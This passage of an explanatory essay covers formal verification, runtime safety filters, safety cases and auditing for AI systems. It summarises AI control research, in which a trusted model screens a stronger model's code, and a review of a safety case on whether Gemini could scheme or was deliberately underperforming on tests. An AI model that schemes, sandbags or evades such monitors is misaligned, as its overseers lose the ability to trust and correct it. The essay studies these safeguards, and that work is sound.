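If a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can eventually detect this by running it, but the gatekeeper can't identify every program that never opens the safe. It can't reliably confirm either compliance or violation for two other rules: a program must not leak a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. A longer rulebook doesn't help much, because any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out some compliant program of about n bits. A time limit makes every question answerable, but checking some programs takes about as long as running them to the limit.

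The theorem applies to gatekeepers that must judge every possible program correctly. Engineers can avoid the problem by rejecting any program without a proof. The gatekeeper then rejects some safe programs but never admits one that is unsafe by its rule. Pérez-Acle analyses a version of this compromise in which the gatekeeper has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, hard cases were rare unless someone built them on purpose. The theorem therefore limits how useful a gatekeeper can be, but it does not make guaranteed safe AI impossible.

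The practical question is whether anyone can find proofs for the programs people want to run. It helps that a proof can be much easier to check than to find. For the braking car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its deceleration under full braking. While the car brakes fully, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so h stays constant. If the car starts braking while h is positive, the gap can never reach zero. A checker needs to confirm only the two rates and the starting condition, without simulating any runs.

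Control theorists call a function like h a barrier function. It may be impossible to write one by hand for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn one. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, describes this as leaving the search to AI while the checker stays "small and trusted". The checker still has to confirm that the learned function has the right properties everywhere, which is itself a neural-network verification problem.

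Dalrymple and colleagues think their approach could stay competitive with AI systems that have no guarantees. They want developers whose systems exceed some level of risk or capability to have to demonstrate safety, as aircraft makers already do. But a developer who waits for a world model and a proof may lose to one who doesn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage only if it also applied to competitors in other countries. The best evidence on whether the approach can stay competitive comes from a programme that set out to make it so.

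### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, chose David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, to lead its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. Success in such areas was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

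In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA dropped the strand that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The decision did not mean that the gatekeeper could not work.

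The other change concerns adoption. By May 2026, according to Ammann, who now directs the programme, timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely". ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient. It moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to verification tools and chose cybersecurity as the first area of application. The programme is due to end in 2027. ARIA had money and a strong interest in gatekeepers, but it decided that it could not count on the third premise in time.

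The technical work in ARIA's programme still draws on CPS ideas. Its researchers want to describe systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks, state requirements in probabilistic temporal logic, and use certificates such as barrier functions to show that the requirements are met. One kind of requirement would limit the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. But the tools no longer focus on controlling cyber-physical systems and now also cover ordinary software and computer hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for links between parts of critical infrastructure. He cited DARPA's HACMS program, not NSF's program, as evidence that such software can be secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

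### AI-written proofs about software

AI developers and formal-methods researchers now work together on verified software. They use language models to write proofs about the ordinary programs that people and AI systems depend on. This avoids the hardest parts of guaranteed safe AI. A program's instructions have an exact meaning, so the world model can be a description of a processor and an operating system.

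Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method. The existing tests already required the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The researchers turned that requirement into a formal statement about the compiled program, and Claude proved that it holds for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test.

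The core of Rocq, an established proof checker, checked each proof, so the researchers did not have to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. The checker is essential because no person could read either amount.

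These guarantees cover only the chosen entry points, and a library can still return a wrong answer without crashing. The environment model assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a simplified Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof covering a whole x86 program running on Linux. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) says he believes it is the first of its kind. Claude also failed to prove some of the OSS-Fuzz targets, and Anthropic is releasing the specifications for those targets without proofs.

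"Does not crash" is an unusually easy requirement because it is nearly the same for every program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind addressed harder requirements by proving security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read past messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the proof checker Lean, and an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that Lean cannot verify, so people have to trust them. At one line for every 250 lines of proof, that is far less to review than the proof itself, but it is still a lot.

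An error in those lines could make a valid proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They add that formalising code is an excellent way to find bugs even when it does not settle whether the code is correct. Wang and colleagues' tests support their concern, since some AI-written specifications let faulty programs pass. Ammann expects the same shift, and ARIA spends part of its money on tools that help people examine specifications and hidden assumptions.

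Governments are interested in using such proofs to contain AI systems. In August 2026, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, held a workshop on formal methods for securing AI in national security and critical infrastructure. The laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes formal methods as a potential source of "guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems whose behaviour is unpredictable. A verified firewall, for instance, could limit which machines an AI agent can reach, whatever the agent is trying to do. It would not stop the agent from deceiving someone in a message the firewall allows through.

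## Certification and safety cases

Even when a proof is valid, somebody has to decide whether its assumptions are good enough for the system to go into service. A regulator makes that decision for an airliner, while the developer usually makes it for an AI model. They rely on different evidence because they have to convince different people.

| | Who must be convinced | By what evidence |
|---|---|---|
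| Proof | Anyone who trusts the checker and accepts the specification and world model | Deductions that the checker can follow |
| Model evaluation | The developer, and outsiders who read the results | The model's behaviour on chosen tasks |
| Safety case | A reviewer who must accept or reject a stated use | An argument that draws on proofs, tests, operating records and the way the company works |
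| Certificate | People who cannot examine the evidence, such as passengers | An authorised body's finding that the evidence meets a standard |

A proof about the braking car shows that the controller stops the car in time if the brakes deliver a deceleration of b. An evaluation measures how many pedestrians the camera's network recognises. A safety case must also explain why the brakes will deliver b on a wet road and what happens when mud covers the sensor. A certifier who finds those explanations weak can refuse the car even if the proof is sound.

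### The National Academies study

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is about the gap between evaluation and certification. George Pappas, a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee that wrote it. The nine other members who completed the study included Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, and Jonathan How of MIT. IBM and Microsoft each had a member on the committee, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had none. Open Philanthropy, which had also helped pay for SLES, paid for the study.

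The committee's central finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have "different methods, standards, and cultures". Safety engineers write a functional specification for each component, but a learned component has only its training examples. Safety engineers also start by defining the conditions in which a system will operate, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to look for methods that work everywhere. Machine-learning evaluations usually measure a model's accuracy on a task, and the committee found very little work on evaluating whole systems in the settings where people use them. It also found "minimal interaction" between the two communities.

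The National Academies point to the CPS initiative as a model for closing the gap. They call for a similar national effort on "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world.

The committee limited "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. It excluded the concerns of the wider AI safety debate, which it called "broader and less well defined", without denying their urgency. It also did not focus on chatbots. An AI safety funder thus paid for a study in the CPS tradition that is little help in certifying a language model. The committee did conclude that existing verification methods cannot scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

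### From 97% to one in a billion

The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone.

The two figures measure different things. The 97.0% is the share of images for which EfficientNet, a 2019 network, included the right label among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right about 84% of the time. The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹, but aviation authorities apply that figure to catastrophic failures per flight hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so if any wrong label could cause a crash, the classifier would need an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ per image. But many wrong labels are harmless, as the Berkeley falsification study found, so converting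 one figure into the other requires a model of the whole system.

Testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in practice. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 10⁻⁹ falls to 5% when n is about 3 billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about 3 billion independent trials with no failures. If each trial is a flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years. A camera could take 3 billion pictures in about three years, but pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials.

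Engineers instead combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. Suppose a car has six obstacle detectors and brakes if any of them detects something. If each detector misses 3% of obstacles and the misses are fully independent, the probability that all six miss is 0.03⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is just below the target, which five detectors would not meet.

Now suppose that one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects all six detectors, such as an unusual vehicle that appears in nobody's training data. All six will miss the same obstacle in at least 0.03 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ of cases, about 300,000 times the target. Detectors trained on similar data may well fail together in this way. Extra detectors also cause more false alarms. If each raises a false alarm 3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the six will do so 17% of the time.

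### Safe systems with unsafe parts

The CPS approach is to make the system safe even though one of its components is not. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted component takes over from a complex one when safety is at risk, as in Lui Sha's Simplex, the backup design that the Verified AI paper recommended. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe, and switches to it before that stops being true. Engineers verify the monitor and the simple controller without having to prove anything about the complex one. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the control laws of the older 747.

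Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a parked lorry at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, it has to brake before the gap shrinks to 25 metres, because the network might accelerate before the next check. At a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car would travel about 2 metres in that tenth of a second and then need 25.8 metres to stop, so the monitor has to brake if the gap is below about 27.8 metres. If it applies the same calculation at every speed, the car cannot hit the lorry, however badly the network drives.

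The proof still depends on the measured gap. If a camera network measures the gap and fails to detect the lorry, the monitor fails too.

Control engineers call this kind of monitor and its fallback a safety filter. In *Human–AI Safety* (2024), Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac propose safety filters for generative AI. Both earned doctorates at Berkeley under VeHICaL investigators, so the connection to CPS research is fairly direct. They argue that developers cannot judge an AI system's outputs in isolation, because the harm depends on how people respond over time, so they treat the AI and its user as one system with a feedback loop. The filter would predict where a conversation could lead and intervene while the AI could still avoid a bad outcome.

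However, a filter needs an unsafe state it can recognise and a safe fallback. The car has both, since it can measure the gap and brake. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may cause harm days after the conversation ends. Refusing to answer is not always safe either, for example if the user is describing the symptoms of a heart attack.

Bajcsy and Fisac reply that a model could learn to recognise unsafe states from human feedback, so nobody has to write them down by hand, and that generative models could help predict how users will respond. This makes a filter possible in more situations, but it loses part of Simplex's appeal because the monitor is now a learned component with its own error rate, and a proof about the filter holds only if the filter's predictions of human behaviour are right.

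Some language-model tasks do have a usable fallback. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, used GPT-3.5 as a trusted model to rate how suspicious programs looked when written by the stronger GPT-4. In one version, the system replaced suspicious programs with GPT-3.5's own. The design closely resembles Simplex, but most of the researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they aimed to guard against models that deliberately cause harm. The resemblance alone is poor evidence that the idea came from CPS research.

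### Safety cases for frontier AI

The history of safety cases is clearer and mostly British. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case to a regulator. British law has required this of offshore installations since 1992, and the nuclear industry already had a similar practice. The National Academies cite Tim Kelly's 1998 thesis at the University of York for the general concept.

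The idea reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, largely through Britain as well. In August 2024, Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Safety Institute described the institute's work on safety cases. Marie Buhl and colleagues published *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* that October.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies. Most of the safety cases they found make a conditional claim and support it with tests, and formal methods are only one of seven kinds of evidence in their classification. They found three common weaknesses:

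- Many cases claim that a system is "no worse than" another without showing that the other system is safe or setting a threshold.
- Many do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is.
- No more than 10% of the studies link the claims to monitoring after release.

They recommend that every safety case specify its comparators and thresholds, its criteria for good evidence, and the events that require a new review. Specifying these events matters more for AI than for aircraft, because aircraft software stays fixed after certification, whereas a company that builds on somebody else's language model may find that the model has changed without notice. One type of claim in their templates closely matches runtime assurance. The claim is that a system is safe within tested limits and will halt, reduce its functions or hand over to a person if it leaves them.

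*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the kind of review that a safety engineer would expect. Six people with backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have enough of either.

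The reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they wrote their own, which included any single incident costing more than $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory. DeepMind had restricted the claim to internal deployment without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all 185,000 Google employees. In formal verification terms, the specification φ, the system S and the environment E were all incompletely defined.

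They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a trading error in 2012, cost Knight Capital about $460 million, which is below their own threshold. Because both incidents were accidents, they show that a harmful change can get past ordinary oversight, but not how much stealth a model would need to get one through on purpose.

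Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also doubted the comparison between AI systems and human employees, partly because many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, which is the problem that undermined the six detectors.

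The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it only as research. They had little contact with the company and set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter a developer's bias. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and others imagine a robot manufacturer wanting to use an AI coding agent. The manufacturer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers do not supply one to their customers.

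Little of this work on safety cases came through CPS. The reviewers asked for S, E and φ, but they drew on car, aviation and nuclear practice, on the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and on Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and John Rushby. Rushby is a prominent formal-methods researcher, so the two traditions overlap. CPS contributed more to runtime assurance and safety filters, although Simplex is older than the NSF program and Sha's example came from aviation.

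### The new auditors

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and no date has been set for the audits to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

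Internal standards are also an odd basis for certification. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. If each AI company writes its own standard, its auditor can report only whether the company met it, and a weak standard is easier to meet. Some auditors want rules for their own profession too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord behind these commitments, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case. Both pieces come from people in the audit business, who have a commercial interest in the outcome.

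One existing candidate is ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can meet it by having suitable procedures, whether or not a particular model is safe. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September that would test advanced models before release. That body might produce another standard. Auditors could also review safety cases, but the DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round on one model and one kind of risk.

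The companies plan controls to monitor their models' "alignment" in critical areas and to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could check much of the second aim by comparing the access logs with a list of permitted systems. Before an auditor could check alignment, somebody would have to write down what to look for.
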